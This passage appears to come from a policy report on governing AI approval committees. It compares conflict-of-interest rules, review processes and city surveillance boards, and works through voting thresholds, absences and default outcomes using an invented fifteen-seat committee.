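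The change followed advice from ICANN's committee of governments and took about a year and a half, according to *ICANN slaps open-mic ban on conflicted lawyers* (Murphy, 2025). Registries and registrars had also objected to the exemption when the policy council reviewed its disclosure form in 2023, while intellectual property lawyers had defended it. Opponents of the new code argued that lawyers in private practice sometimes have a duty not to name their clients. Supporters replied that the United States and other countries already require similar disclosures from lobbyists.

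The supporters have the better argument, because a client can usually release a lawyer from the duty of confidentiality. Under the code, the client must choose between being named and having nobody speak for it. Having to choose can harm a company with an unannounced product or patent, but otherwise everyone else would have to negotiate with someone whose aims they don't know. Some commenters wanted specific exceptions or a minimum dollar amount. ICANN (2025) added neither, because it did not yet know enough to define exceptions and because the code also covers non-financial interests.

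Outsiders cannot easily judge how the code has been enforced in 2026. Complaints go to the chair of the relevant group, who can briefly remove someone from a discussion, and serious violations can lead to a ban from ICANN's processes. No ban under the code appears to have become public. The code does not require chairs to publish complaints, and ICANN's ombuds has no power to investigate violations. Few public cases could mean that people comply, that nobody can prove a colleague has a secret client, or that chairs are reluctant to punish someone whose vote they will need later.

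Even full disclosure may not make people discount biased advice enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not fully correct for it. The participants were strangers, whereas committee members meet repeatedly and can learn whom to trust. But the result is a good reason not to let a conflicted member vote just because everyone knows about the conflict.

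### Confidentiality at JTC 21

JTC 21's rules, by contrast, protect participants' anonymity. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that the body's code of conduct commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" when they use information that is not in the official minutes, unless those people consent. Members may name their own employer, but they cannot, for example, warn outsiders that four people who supported a weak test all work for the same company.

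The minutes are not public either, and another rule restricts working documents to the standards bodies. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to make the work more open, refers readers to their national standards body for details because ongoing projects are confidential.

Confidentiality may make it easier for engineers to concede a point, because their employer's customers won't read about it. It also protects drafts, which may contain copyrighted material that the standards bodies want to sell. These are decent reasons to keep individual remarks and draft texts private, but weak ones for hiding who the committee's members are and who pays them.

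### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that had tried to count JTC 21's members, asked the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold these documents. Five officials in its AI Office could open JTC 21's folders on an online platform, but the Commission maintained that CEN and CENELEC held any documents in them.

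The group had already complained to the European Ombudsman on July 16. It wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, including public minutes and a requirement that consultants name their clients. The Commission's rules call for publishing agendas, minutes and participants' submissions, but the Ombudsman has opened a separate inquiry into how well the Commission applies them.

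On September 26 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry. She sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025). In its reply of February 2026, the Commission argued that it would have to refuse access to minutes even if it held them, because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also saw no overriding public interest in disclosing papers about standards that had no legal effect yet.

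The European Ombudsman was not satisfied with this. In a letter of April 30, 2026, she pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ruled only on finished standards and had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss the Commission's legal means of making the standards bodies more open.

On November 25, sixteen months after the complaint, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the bodies more transparent, and made "a series of suggestions", which the published summary does not list. The office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked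 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it is not evidence that JTC 21 is balanced or free from capture. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, but Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reported that EU institutions had followed 78% of them. That rate may be too optimistic here, because the Commission could follow the advice by asking CEN and CENELEC for more openness, and these private organisations could refuse.

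*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal for a regulation to replace the existing law on standards. The European Parliament and the member governments could add a duty to publish members' employers and clients. That duty would help with future standards, but CEN and CENELEC had published the first of the requested AI standards before the Ombudsman decided the case.

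### Recusal and the FDA's waivers

Members of a multi-stakeholder body are there to represent interests, so a rule that excluded everyone with an interest would leave it with no members. ICANN's code therefore treats most declared interests as acceptable. ICANN's board has been stricter with itself, and in 2012 it gave decisions on the new domain endings to a committee of directors who had no conflicts of interest.

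The FDA has one of the most developed systems for deciding who must withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Federal criminal law bars voting members of FDA advisory committees from taking part in matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer. Before a meeting, members confidentially report their relevant investments, jobs, grants and consulting work. Agency staff, rather than the member or the chair, then decide who has a conflict.

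The FDA can grant a waiver that lets a member with a conflict of interest take part if it certifies in writing that the need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict. It must normally publish the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with its reasons and the type and size of the financial interest. Under 2008 guidance, staff were to generally exclude anyone with more than $50,000 in conflicting interests and to consider waivers below that amount.

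Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007, then removed the caps in 2012 after FDA officials complained that strict conflict rules made it harder to fill seats. The complaint is plausible because companies often hire the leading specialists in a disease, but slow appointments can also leave seats empty. The studies of FDA votes suggest excluding mainly the members whose only tie is to the sponsor.

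A simple calculation shows how excluding the wrong people can do harm. Suppose a nine-member committee decides by majority. Seven members vote independently and are each right 70% of the time, and the other two have ties to the applicant.

| The two members with ties | Unsafe systems approved if they vote | Unsafe systems approved if they withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Always vote to approve | 35% | 13% |
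| Are honest and right 70% of the time | 10% | 13% |
| Are honest and right 95% of the time | 4% | 13% |

Withdrawal of the two conflicted specialists helps a lot if they are biased and does little harm if they are honest but no better informed than the others. If they are honest and exceptionally good, it triples the number of unsafe approvals. A committee can reduce this harm by letting conflicted specialists answer questions in an open session before they leave. The FDA does something similar with industry representatives, who sit on many of its committees without a vote.

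An AI approval committee could usefully define a conflict of interest as a stake in the particular application. An AI company's employee could then vote on general testing rules but not on their employer's model. US rules similarly let advisory committee members take part in many general matters that affect their employer only as one of a larger group. Competitors' employees would also have to withdraw, because they gain from a refusal. Since so few companies build frontier models, most developers' representatives would have to sit out votes on particular applications. It may be simpler to let developers join the discussion but not vote.

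Civil society members may have no financial stake in a product but have campaigned against it for years. A rule against strong opinions would remove many of the people who know the product's dangers best, and a developer could use it to get rid of critics. It seems better to exclude members only if they have committed to voting a particular way or their funding depends on the result.

Whoever appoints the members should not be the only judge of their conflicts of interest. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) describes a complaint by four civil society organisations alleging a conflict of interest in the Commission's choice of a Special Envoy for Industrial AI. The complaint alone does not prove the conflict. But an institution that has just announced an appointment has a reason to find it acceptable, so an ethics officer who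 answers to someone else would be more credible.

Even a good recusal rule can miss payments made after a vote. The journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2018 that 40 of 107 doctors on FDA drug panels later received more than $10,000 from the makers of drugs they had voted to approve, or from competitors. This does not show that anyone had promised them money, since companies also seek out respected doctors for ordinary reasons. An AI committee could bar members from working for an applicant for a year or two after a vote, but this would make its seats less attractive to people who expect to return to industry.

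When approval requires a fixed number of votes, each recusal or vacancy makes a decision easier to block. The rules should therefore set the threshold as a share of the members eligible to vote and require a minimum number of voters.

### ICANN's Independent Review Process

A company or group that believes ICANN has harmed it by breaking its own bylaws can bring a claim to outside arbitrators under the Independent Review Process. The panel usually has three members. It decides whether ICANN followed its rules and does not replace ICANN's judgement with its own. Early rulings were widely treated as advisory, but the bylaws have made rulings binding since 2016.

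These six cases are among the best known, and are not a representative sample.

| Claimant and subject | Filed | Decided | Months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM Registry, .xxx | June 2008 | February 2010 | 20 | ICANN lost |
| DotConnectAfrica, .africa | October 2013 | July 2015 | 21 | ICANN lost |
| Booking.com, .hotels | March 2014 | March 2015 | 12 | ICANN won |
| Amazon, .amazon | March 2016 | July 2017 | 16 | ICANN lost |
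| Afilias, .web | November 2018 | May 2021 | 30 | ICANN lost in part |
| Namecheap, .org and .info prices | February 2020 | December 2022 | 34 | ICANN lost in part |

Panels were willing to rule against ICANN, but only two of the five claimants that won at least part of their case eventually got what they wanted. ICM received .xxx in 2011 and Amazon received .amazon in 2020. DotConnectAfrica won a second review of its application, but the application failed and a rival received .africa.

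The Amazon case is the best example of review correcting undue influence. Governments, led by Brazil and Peru, had opposed the company's application because of the Amazon region, and ICANN's board rejected it on their advice. The panel's majority found that the board had deferred to the governments without properly judging for itself whether the public interest justified a refusal. It is arguable whether the governments had captured the decision, since they may have had good reasons that they did not state, but the board could not simply adopt their conclusion.

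Review did less for the people who had opposed removing the price caps on .org domains. Namecheap, a registrar, challenged the decision, and the panel found that ICANN had been too secretive and that its board, not its staff, should have decided. But the panel did not restore the caps. A review limited to procedure can make a body repeat a decision properly, but the new decision may be no better.

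The dispute over .web shows how long a case can take when outside review sends it back to the board. In July 2016 Nu Dot Co, a small company, won the rights to .web at auction for $135 million. VeriSign, which runs .com, had secretly provided the money. Afilias, the runner-up, argued that this broke the auction rules. In 2021 the review panel found that ICANN had violated its bylaws by failing to decide whether Afilias was right, and sent the question back to ICANN's board. The board sided with Nu Dot Co in 2023, and Afilias's successor then filed a second claim. If the rules had required bidders to name their backers before the auction, ICANN could have settled the matter in 2016.

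All six claimants sold domain names or wanted to run a domain ending. A claimant must show direct harm and may have to pay lawyers for years, so ordinary internet users can rarely bring a case. An AI approval committee could face the same imbalance. A developer would know about a refusal and could afford to appeal, while a job applicant rejected by an unsafe system might never know that the system was involved. If only developers appeal, members who want to avoid being overruled will learn to approve. Letting civil society groups appeal against approvals would correct this, but would also give a determined opponent a way to delay a product.

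### The Commission's check of standards

The European Commission reviews standards whether or not anyone complains. It writes the request for a standard, follows the drafting, and checks the finished text before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, a citation that gives the standard its legal effect. Seven officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months.

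The European Commission plans to use its own staff for the final check, although it has used outside consultants for other standards. The staff will use a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should fit the law it supports, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and include tests that others can repeat. Its requirements should apply to the product, not to the company's competence or resources. The European Parliament or a member government can object afterwards, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

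The Commission's finding on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI that JTC 21 could not adopt, is the clearest sign that this review can go against industry's convenience. Large technology companies already held certificates under the standard, so they would have saved effort if it had also satisfied the AI Act. The Commission assessed it against Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and objected to both its overall purpose and its concept of risk. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives as well as to others, whereas the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

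This is good evidence that the Commission reads standards carefully, but it does not show that anyone captured the international committee, which wrote its standard for a different purpose. The Commission also says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements. A standard could contain a clear, repeatable test with too low a pass mark, and officials might struggle to reject it if the law gave no number.

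Outside review can also shift lobbying to the reviewer. A company that loses in JTC 21 can try to persuade the Commission, which wants the standards finished and has relatively few people who can assess them. Review is most useful when the second body's money, appointments and information come from different sources than the first's. ICANN's arbitrators mostly meet this condition, because they come from outside the domain industry and have little to gain from its policies. The Commission meets it only partly, because it also requests the standards and pays some of the groups that help write them.

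### How much delay review adds

The six ICANN cases took about 22 months on average. If parties appealed one decision in twenty, appeals of that length would add only about a month to the average decision, but the disputed system would probably be obsolete before the ruling. The Commission spreads its review over the drafting process. Its officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025, while JTC 21 could still change them, and their regular attendance is meant to catch problems that used to lead to rejection at the end. It is hard to say how much time this saved, because the standards were late for other reasons.

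An AI approval committee would need an appeal process much faster than arbitration. The FDA aims to answer a company's formal appeal to a more senior official within 30 days, though that official works for the same agency. An outside panel could perhaps meet a similar deadline if its members were already appointed and could see the full test record from the start. It would also need a rule on deployment during an appeal. Keeping a refused system off the market for another month is usually tolerable, but if a civil society group appeals against an approval, the panel should be able to suspend deployment when the alleged harm would be hard to reverse.

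## Committees that have already ruled on AI deployments

The mixed committees that have ruled on particular AI systems mostly advise a city council, a police force or a company, which makes the decision. Several cases concern automated licence plate readers, cameras that use AI to read number plates and build a searchable database of passing cars.

### Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission

Oakland, California, passed an ordinance in 2018 that requires its council to approve any new surveillance technology. The city's Privacy Advisory Commission reviews each proposal first. The commission has nine seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one at-large and one for the mayor, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2025).

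Oakland city staff send the commission an impact report and a draft policy for using the technology, and the commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) lets staff go straight to the council if the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days. The commission therefore cannot block a proposal by stalling, and the council can decide without its recommendation if deadlock or a shortage of members makes it miss the deadline.

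The commission was influential early on. CityLab (2019) credited its work with bringing Oakland and San Francisco close to becoming the first US cities to ban facial recognition. Oakland adopted its ban that year, and the 2021 ordinance extended it to predictive policing software.

The commission had less success with a police plan for a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, which makes license plate readers. The plan would keep about 290 existing cameras, add 40 that can turn and zoom, let businesses share their own camera feeds, and combine everything in one database. Local News Matters reported that the commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October 2025 because of the risk to privacy. Two members soon resigned, complaining of a growing emphasis on mass surveillance at both the commission and the council.

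In November the Oakland City Council's public safety committee split 2–2 on a plate-reader contract. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reported that the tie would keep the contract from the full council. Four weeks later the full council approved it 7–1, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025). A tied vote does little to stop a proposal if supporters can take it to another body.

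The council's decision is not good evidence of capture. The police said carjackings had fallen from 40 a month to 24 after the cameras arrived, and many residents and business owners wanted more cameras. The fall may have had other causes, such as a programme that offers services to people involved in violence. But elected councillors can reasonably weigh crime against privacy differently than a privacy commission does.

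Only five commissioners took part in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's June 2026 meeting. That was exactly the quorum, so the meeting would have been cancelled if any of them had been absent. The minutes in the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) show that all five voted yes on every motion, including favourable recommendations on six annual reports about plate readers, drones and other tools. The minutes record no discussion of five of the seven reports and requests.

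Most of these were routine reports on tools already in use, so the record does not necessarily show rubber-stamping. Four of the five commissioners had also been members in November 2025, so the change in tone did not come from replacing most of the commission. The commission's July agenda included allegations that two intelligence-sharing networks had obtained Flock data illegally.

### San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board

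San Diego reserved seats on its board for people with particular expertise. *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 2, Article 6, Division 00* (San Diego City Council, 2022) has the mayor appoint nine unpaid members, subject to council confirmation. One must be an auditor or accountant, one a computer security professional, one a specialist in open government, and at least one a specialist in privacy or civil rights. At least four must come from groups that protect communities subject to disproportionate surveillance. The ordinance bars people with certain financial ties to firms that sell surveillance equipment or data.

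The board had far too much to review. A second ordinance in 2022, known as TRUST, gave the city one year to put all its existing surveillance technologies, more than 300 of them, through the board and the council. *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years* (Wray, 2023) reports that none had completed the process by July 2023, when the council unanimously extended the deadline to 2026. Even with the extension, the board's volunteers would have had to review seven or eight technologies a month, according to StateScoop.

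The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's first case was a police plan for 500 streetlight cameras with license plate readers. The board voted against the plan in 2023, but the city council approved the cameras anyway. A draft of the board's advice, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, said the police had not provided "critical information" that the law required.

In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to narrow the board's remit (KPBS, 2024). The new exemptions include security cameras at public facilities, a police database and city staff on federal task forces (Courthouse News).

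The board then lost four members in five months, which left it without a quorum. According to KPBS's *San Diego's surveillance watchdog hobbled as mayor leaves vacancies unfilled* (2024), Mayor Todd Gloria had sent the council no nominees that year, although 12 people had applied over the previous twelve months. Gloria had criticised the TRUST ordinance, and one former member thought the delay was intentional. The mayor's office replied that few applicants met the strict requirements for each seat, but it did not say how many of the 12 met them.

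While the board could not meet, the police proposed looser rules on placing cameras to a council committee, which approved them. The council could make appointments itself once a seat had been empty for 45 days, and its president soon called for nominations, as KPBS's *San Diego council president calls for nominations to Privacy Advisory Board* (2024) reported. A second appointing authority is therefore useful, but it has to fill seats before the board loses its quorum.

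By November 2025 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board was working again. In its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the board advised the city council to stop using license plate readers until the police had made a long list of changes. A week later a council committee unanimously set this advice aside, according to 10News. In December the full council voted 5–3 to keep the readers while reviewing 54 police technologies (Figueroa, *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network*, 2025).

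The advice still had some effect. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025), though agreeing to "consider" a recommendation commits them to very little.

Also in December, the city acquired Flock Nova, software that combines police data from several sources, without telling the board, the council or the public. The police said they were not using it, and considered it exempt because it analysed data from tools that already had approval. According to *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (Axios, 2026), the board's chair, Tim Blood, did not dispute that reading but wanted board members to have a say in close cases. Whenever a developer updated an approved system, an AI approval committee would face the same question of whether the existing approval was enough.

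The council eventually did more than the board had asked. On November 16, 2026, it voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the Flock contract, according to PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a newspaper article that a group campaigning against the cameras reposted. An attempt earlier that year to cancel the contract through the budget had fallen one vote short, Voice of San Diego reported.

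Public pressure probably influenced this result more than the board's advice, since the council already knew the board's view when it voted to keep the cameras. After that vote, opposition to plate readers grew across the country, and many residents feared that immigration officers would get the data. But the TRUST ordinance also requires the city to re-certify its surveillance technologies every year (Times of San Diego, *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition*, 2025). Opponents who lose one vote therefore have a scheduled chance to try again.

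The backlog was down to 24 technologies in about 11 departments by July 2026, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). Some technologies may have been exempted rather than reviewed, so the drop from 300 may overstate how many the board reviewed.

### The West Midlands data ethics committee

In England, West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019 to advise them on tools from the force's data laboratory. Its members have included lawyers, computer scientists and people with experience of policing or community work. The committee publishes its advice, but the chief constable makes the decision.

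In its first year the committee raised concerns about a model that scored known offenders on their risk of committing serious crimes, and asked for more information. In 2020 the developers of another tool, which was supposed to predict serious violence, found a coding error that had made it look far more accurate than it was. The committee declined to support further work on the tool in that form, and the police never used it in operations. The committee deserves no credit for finding the error, but the public learned about the failure because the committee published its papers.

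Marion Oswald, the legal scholar who chaired the committee, argued in a 2022 article that this kind of review needs clear law and national standards alongside it. She knew the committee from the inside, but she was also assessing her own work. A figure for how often the force followed the committee's advice would be hard to interpret, because the committee often asked for changes or more information, and a force can answer questions without changing much.

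The committee can advise only on projects that are submitted to it. In January 2026 the chief constable admitted that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had generated a reference to a football match that never took place, which the force then cited when it argued for banning an Israeli club's fans from a game. Reviewing projects in advance is unlikely to catch an officer's everyday use of a chatbot. The committee may also need a new sponsor, since the government plans to abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028.

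### The facial recognition talks and New York's task force

Some multi-stakeholder bodies had to write general rules for AI and never ruled on individual systems. In 2014 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited companies, trade associations and privacy groups to agree on a code of conduct for commercial facial recognition. Anyone could join, and the group worked by consensus.

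Nine privacy and consumer advocates walked out of talks on facial recognition in June 2015, after sixteen months. They said no company or trade association would accept even a rule requiring firms to get consent before identifying a stranger by name on a public street. A year later, the remaining participants, mostly from industry, published voluntary guidelines that left out that rule.

The guidelines lost much of their credibility because of the walkout, but they were still issued because the process did not require civil society's support. If civil society had formed a separate chamber whose approval was necessary, the advocates could have blocked the text. But blocking it would not have protected anyone on the street because, as with Do Not Track, companies could do as they liked if the talks failed.

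Under a 2018 New York City law, Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed officials, academics and advocates to a task force on automated decisions. Its job was to recommend how the city should oversee software that helps agencies make decisions about people. The members wanted to know which systems the agencies used, but the city did not give them a full list, and the law did not require it to. In April 2019, two members, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, warned the city council that the task force could not make sensible recommendations without real examples. The task force's final report that November proposed a central office to oversee such systems but did not evaluate any of them.

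Six technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Leibowicz (2025) reports in *Regulating Reality* that it has more than 120 partner organisations, mostly from civil society, and that companies donate while public-interest groups pay no dues. Leibowicz worked on the projects she describes, which include guidance on labelling AI-generated images and video. The guidance is voluntary, so companies have little reason to fight over it, which may help explain why the organisation has survived.

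### Company ethics boards

A company that creates an ethics board chooses its first members, its budget and whether to obey it. Poor choices about any of these can ruin the board.

Google's external AI council failed over its membership. Google announced eight members in March 2019, including Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company. Thousands of employees signed a petition against James's appointment, and another member resigned. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. A separate selection committee, like the one Meta used for its Oversight Board, might have foreseen the reaction.

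Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board that worked for about three years. It met formally twice a year, and members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In 2022 Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. It had not consulted the board about this new use. Nine members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. The fees Axon paid these members evidently did not stop them from opposing the company, and their public resignations had more effect than the board's vote.

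But members can resign only once, and a company can later reverse its decision. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition, which Axon had agreed in 2019 to leave out. Axon called the trial early-stage research.

Meta's Oversight Board is the main example of a company board with binding power. It decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook or Instagram, and Meta has promised to comply. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a trust, so it cannot cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. However, Meta appointed the trustees and will eventually have to decide whether to pay again.

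The board has used its independence to overrule Meta. In 2021 users submitted about a million appeals, and the board ruled on 20 cases and overturned Meta's decision in 14 of them. But its recommendations on general policy do not bind Meta. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily. This suggests that a company will accept binding rulings more readily when each one costs it little. A ruling on a single post costs Meta almost nothing, but a ruling against a new AI model could cost its developer billions of dollars.

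Newer bodies have not gone further. OpenAI's safety and security committee can delay a model's release, but its members are company directors, not representatives of different groups. The council of eight outside experts on well-being that OpenAI added in October 2025 only advises. The scientific panel on AI that the United Nations created in August 2025 assesses research, not products.

### Comparing the failures

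| Body | Binding rulings? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland's commission | No | The council overruled it |
| San Diego's board | No | Backlog and empty seats; the council also overruled it |
| West Midlands committee | No | It sees only the projects that reach it |
| NTIA talks | No | Deadlock, then a walkout |
| New York's task force | No | The city withheld information |
| Google's council | No | Disputed appointments |
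| Axon's board | No | The company bypassed it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | On single posts | The company changed its policies without it |

In half of these cases, someone overruled or bypassed the body, and only the NTIA talks clearly deadlocked. Deadlock would probably be more common on a committee with binding powers. The city boards advise by majority vote, and a vote against a product does not keep it off the market, so members have less reason to hold out and companies have less reason to fight for seats.

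None of the cases clearly shows a company capturing a committee from inside. A vendor gains more by persuading whoever makes the final decision than by capturing an advisory board. In San Diego, Councilmember Henry Foster told Axios he was concerned that a former police captain now worked for Flock. That job change does not prove influence, but the city's ban on financial ties does not apply to it, because the ban covers the advisory board and not the police.

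Officials can also weaken a board without openly rejecting its advice, by leaving its seats empty, sending it incomplete documents, or deciding that a new tool does not need review. All three happened to San Diego's board, though not necessarily on purpose. These methods attract less attention than a public vote, so a committee needs rules against them even if its decisions are binding.

Overload would be harder to fix. Meta's board avoids it by choosing its cases, but an approval committee could not ignore most applications, because developers would be waiting for its decisions. It could review only the riskiest systems, but that would create a reason to lobby over the definition of "risky".

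Eight cases are too few to say how often such committees fail, and they are not a random sample, because walkouts and resignations get more news coverage than useful advice. An older count by the City of Portland found fifteen places outside California with laws for vetting surveillance technology, and little is known about how most of those laws have worked.

None of the eight bodies has ruled on a frontier model. License plate readers have a fairly narrow purpose, and a city can later switch them off. In San Diego, nearly all police officers lost access by noon the day after the council voted. A frontier model has thousands of uses, which no committee could review one by one, and a later vote cannot recall a model that its developer has published for anyone to download.

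## One AI approval committee under different rules

This section uses an example committee to show how seats, votes, attendance and defaults combine. Its seats and its members' opinions are invented, and real members would be less predictable.

The committee has fifteen seats: four for AI developers, three for businesses that deploy AI, three for independent experts, three for civil society and two for government. Developers and deploying businesses together have seven votes, one short of a majority.

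### How much power the seats carry

Suppose first that each group votes as a bloc and that approval needs eight votes. No two groups can approve a system, because the largest pair has 4 + 3 = 7 votes, but any three can, because the smallest three have 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The Banzhaf index measures how often a voter can turn a win into a defeat. It is therefore the same for all five groups, even though government has two seats and the developers have four.

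At ten votes the winning combinations are more uneven:

- Developers and two of the three-seat groups have 10 votes. There are three such combinations, and every group in them is essential.
- Adding government to any of those three gives 12 votes. Everyone except government is essential.
- Developers and all three three-seat groups have 13 votes. Only the developers are essential.
- The three-seat groups and government have 11 votes, and all four are essential.
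- All five groups have 15 votes, and none is essential.

Developers are essential 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 times, each three-seat group 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 times, and government once. The total is 7 + 15 + 1 = 23, so developers have 7/23 of the power, or about 30%.

| Who votes together | Votes needed | Developers | Deploying businesses | Experts | Civil society | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group | 8 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
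| Each group | 10 | 30% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 4% |
| Each group, with the two business groups merged | 8 | 50% (joint) | – | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Each group, with the two business groups merged | 10 | 60% (joint) | – | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Nobody | Any | 27% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 13% |

If developers and deploying businesses merge at a threshold of eight votes, they win with any one other group, and the other three groups must all unite to win without them. The merged bloc accounts for 6 of the 12 cases in which a group is essential to a winning coalition, so it has half the voting power, up from a combined 40% when the two groups vote separately. Raising the threshold to ten makes it harder for business to approve a system alone, but it also lets the merged bloc veto any decision that needs ten votes, including a set of conditions.

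Groups can lose power by merging. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) gives an example in which a voter loses power by absorbing a smaller one. On this committee, if deploying businesses merged with government at a threshold of ten, their joint share of power would fall slightly, from 6/23 (26%) to 25%.

### Absences and the default

A rule that requires "a majority" must specify a majority of what. *Measuring social consensus* (2024) lists four options: all seats, filled seats, members present, and members who do not abstain. If two of the fifteen seats are vacant, two members are absent and two abstain, a majority is eight, seven, six or five votes, respectively.

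Suppose the seven business members want to approve a system and the other eight want to refuse it. With everyone present, approval fails by seven votes to eight. If two civil society members and one expert are absent and only votes cast count, approval passes by seven votes to five, and the two business groups decide alone. Two absences among the eight opponents would have been enough, since approval would then pass by seven votes to six.

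Nobody has to plan this. If each of the other eight members misses one meeting in ten, independently of the others, at least two of them will be away at

1 − 0.9⁸ − 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 19%

of meetings. If each misses one in five, the figure is 50%.

In *Absolute Voting Rules*, the legal scholar Vermeule (2005) recommends setting the voting threshold as a share of all members, rather than of those voting, in some circumstances, partly to stop a well-organised minority from exploiting other members' absence. If approval requires eight of the fifteen seats, the seven business members need an eighth vote no matter how many others are absent. A quorum could give the same protection only if it required fourteen members to attend, and then any two could prevent a meeting by staying away.

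When a threshold is counted over all seats, an absence has the same effect as a vote for the default outcome. Absences therefore don't harm a system's opponents if undecided applications fail, but they help the applicant if undecided applications succeed.

| Rule | All fifteen vote | Two civil society members and one expert absent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needs more than half the votes cast | Refused | Approved |
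| Approval needs 8 of 15 | Refused | Refused |
| Approval needs 10 of 15 | Refused | Refused |
| Approved unless 8 of 15 reject | Refused | Approved |
| Approved unless 10 of 15 reject | Approved | Approved |
| Approval needs a majority of every group | Refused | Refused |

A ten-vote threshold favors opposite sides depending on whether systems are approved or rejected by default. If ten votes are needed to reject a system, the business side's opponents cannot do it alone, because they have only eight. If ten are needed to approve one, any six members can block it, and experts and civil society together have six.

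Requiring a majority of every group is stricter still. Approval takes at least 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 votes, and even 14 may not be enough. The government group has only two seats, so both must vote yes, and one official can block a system that everyone else on the committee supports.

When absences count against approval, members can also block a system by staying away, without openly opposing it. Vermeule thinks this can be useful if an open vote would expose a member to pressure from an interest group. An expert who depends on developers for research contracts might be in that position. But the applicant then never learns what was wrong with the system.

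### If members vote individually

The groups' Banzhaf shares depend heavily on each group voting as a bloc. If all fifteen members vote individually, each has a fifteenth of the power at any threshold counted over all seats, so government's share is 13% whether approval needs eight votes or ten. The merger result also holds only if the business members vote together.

The attendance problem can arise even if the seven business members agree about only one application. Any six members can form a blocking minority when an approval needs ten votes, whichever groups they come from.

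The default also matters when nobody belongs to a bloc. In the next table, every member votes sincerely and has an independent 70% chance of being right about whether a system is safe.

| Rule, with all fifteen voting | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needs 8 votes | 95% | 5% |
| Approval needs 10 votes | 72% | 0.4% |
| Approved unless 10 reject | 99.6% | 28% |
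| Approval needs a majority of every group | 15% | 0.008% |

Requiring a majority of every group blocks most safe systems, even though nobody is acting in bad faith. The two officials must both approve, which happens for a safe system only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and four other groups must also agree.

The calculation shows that when votes are counted over all seats, absences block many safe systems. With three members absent, a threshold of eight approves 72% of safe systems instead of 95%, and a threshold of ten approves 25% instead of 72%. Vermeule notes that Keith Dougherty and Julian Edward compared the two ways of counting mathematically and, by most of their criteria, preferred counting only the votes cast. Their model assumed that nobody stayed away or abstained for strategic reasons, which is hard to accept for a committee where one side gains from thin attendance. Counting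 all seats is still the safer choice here, but only if absent members have substitutes.

### A hiring tool with measured bias

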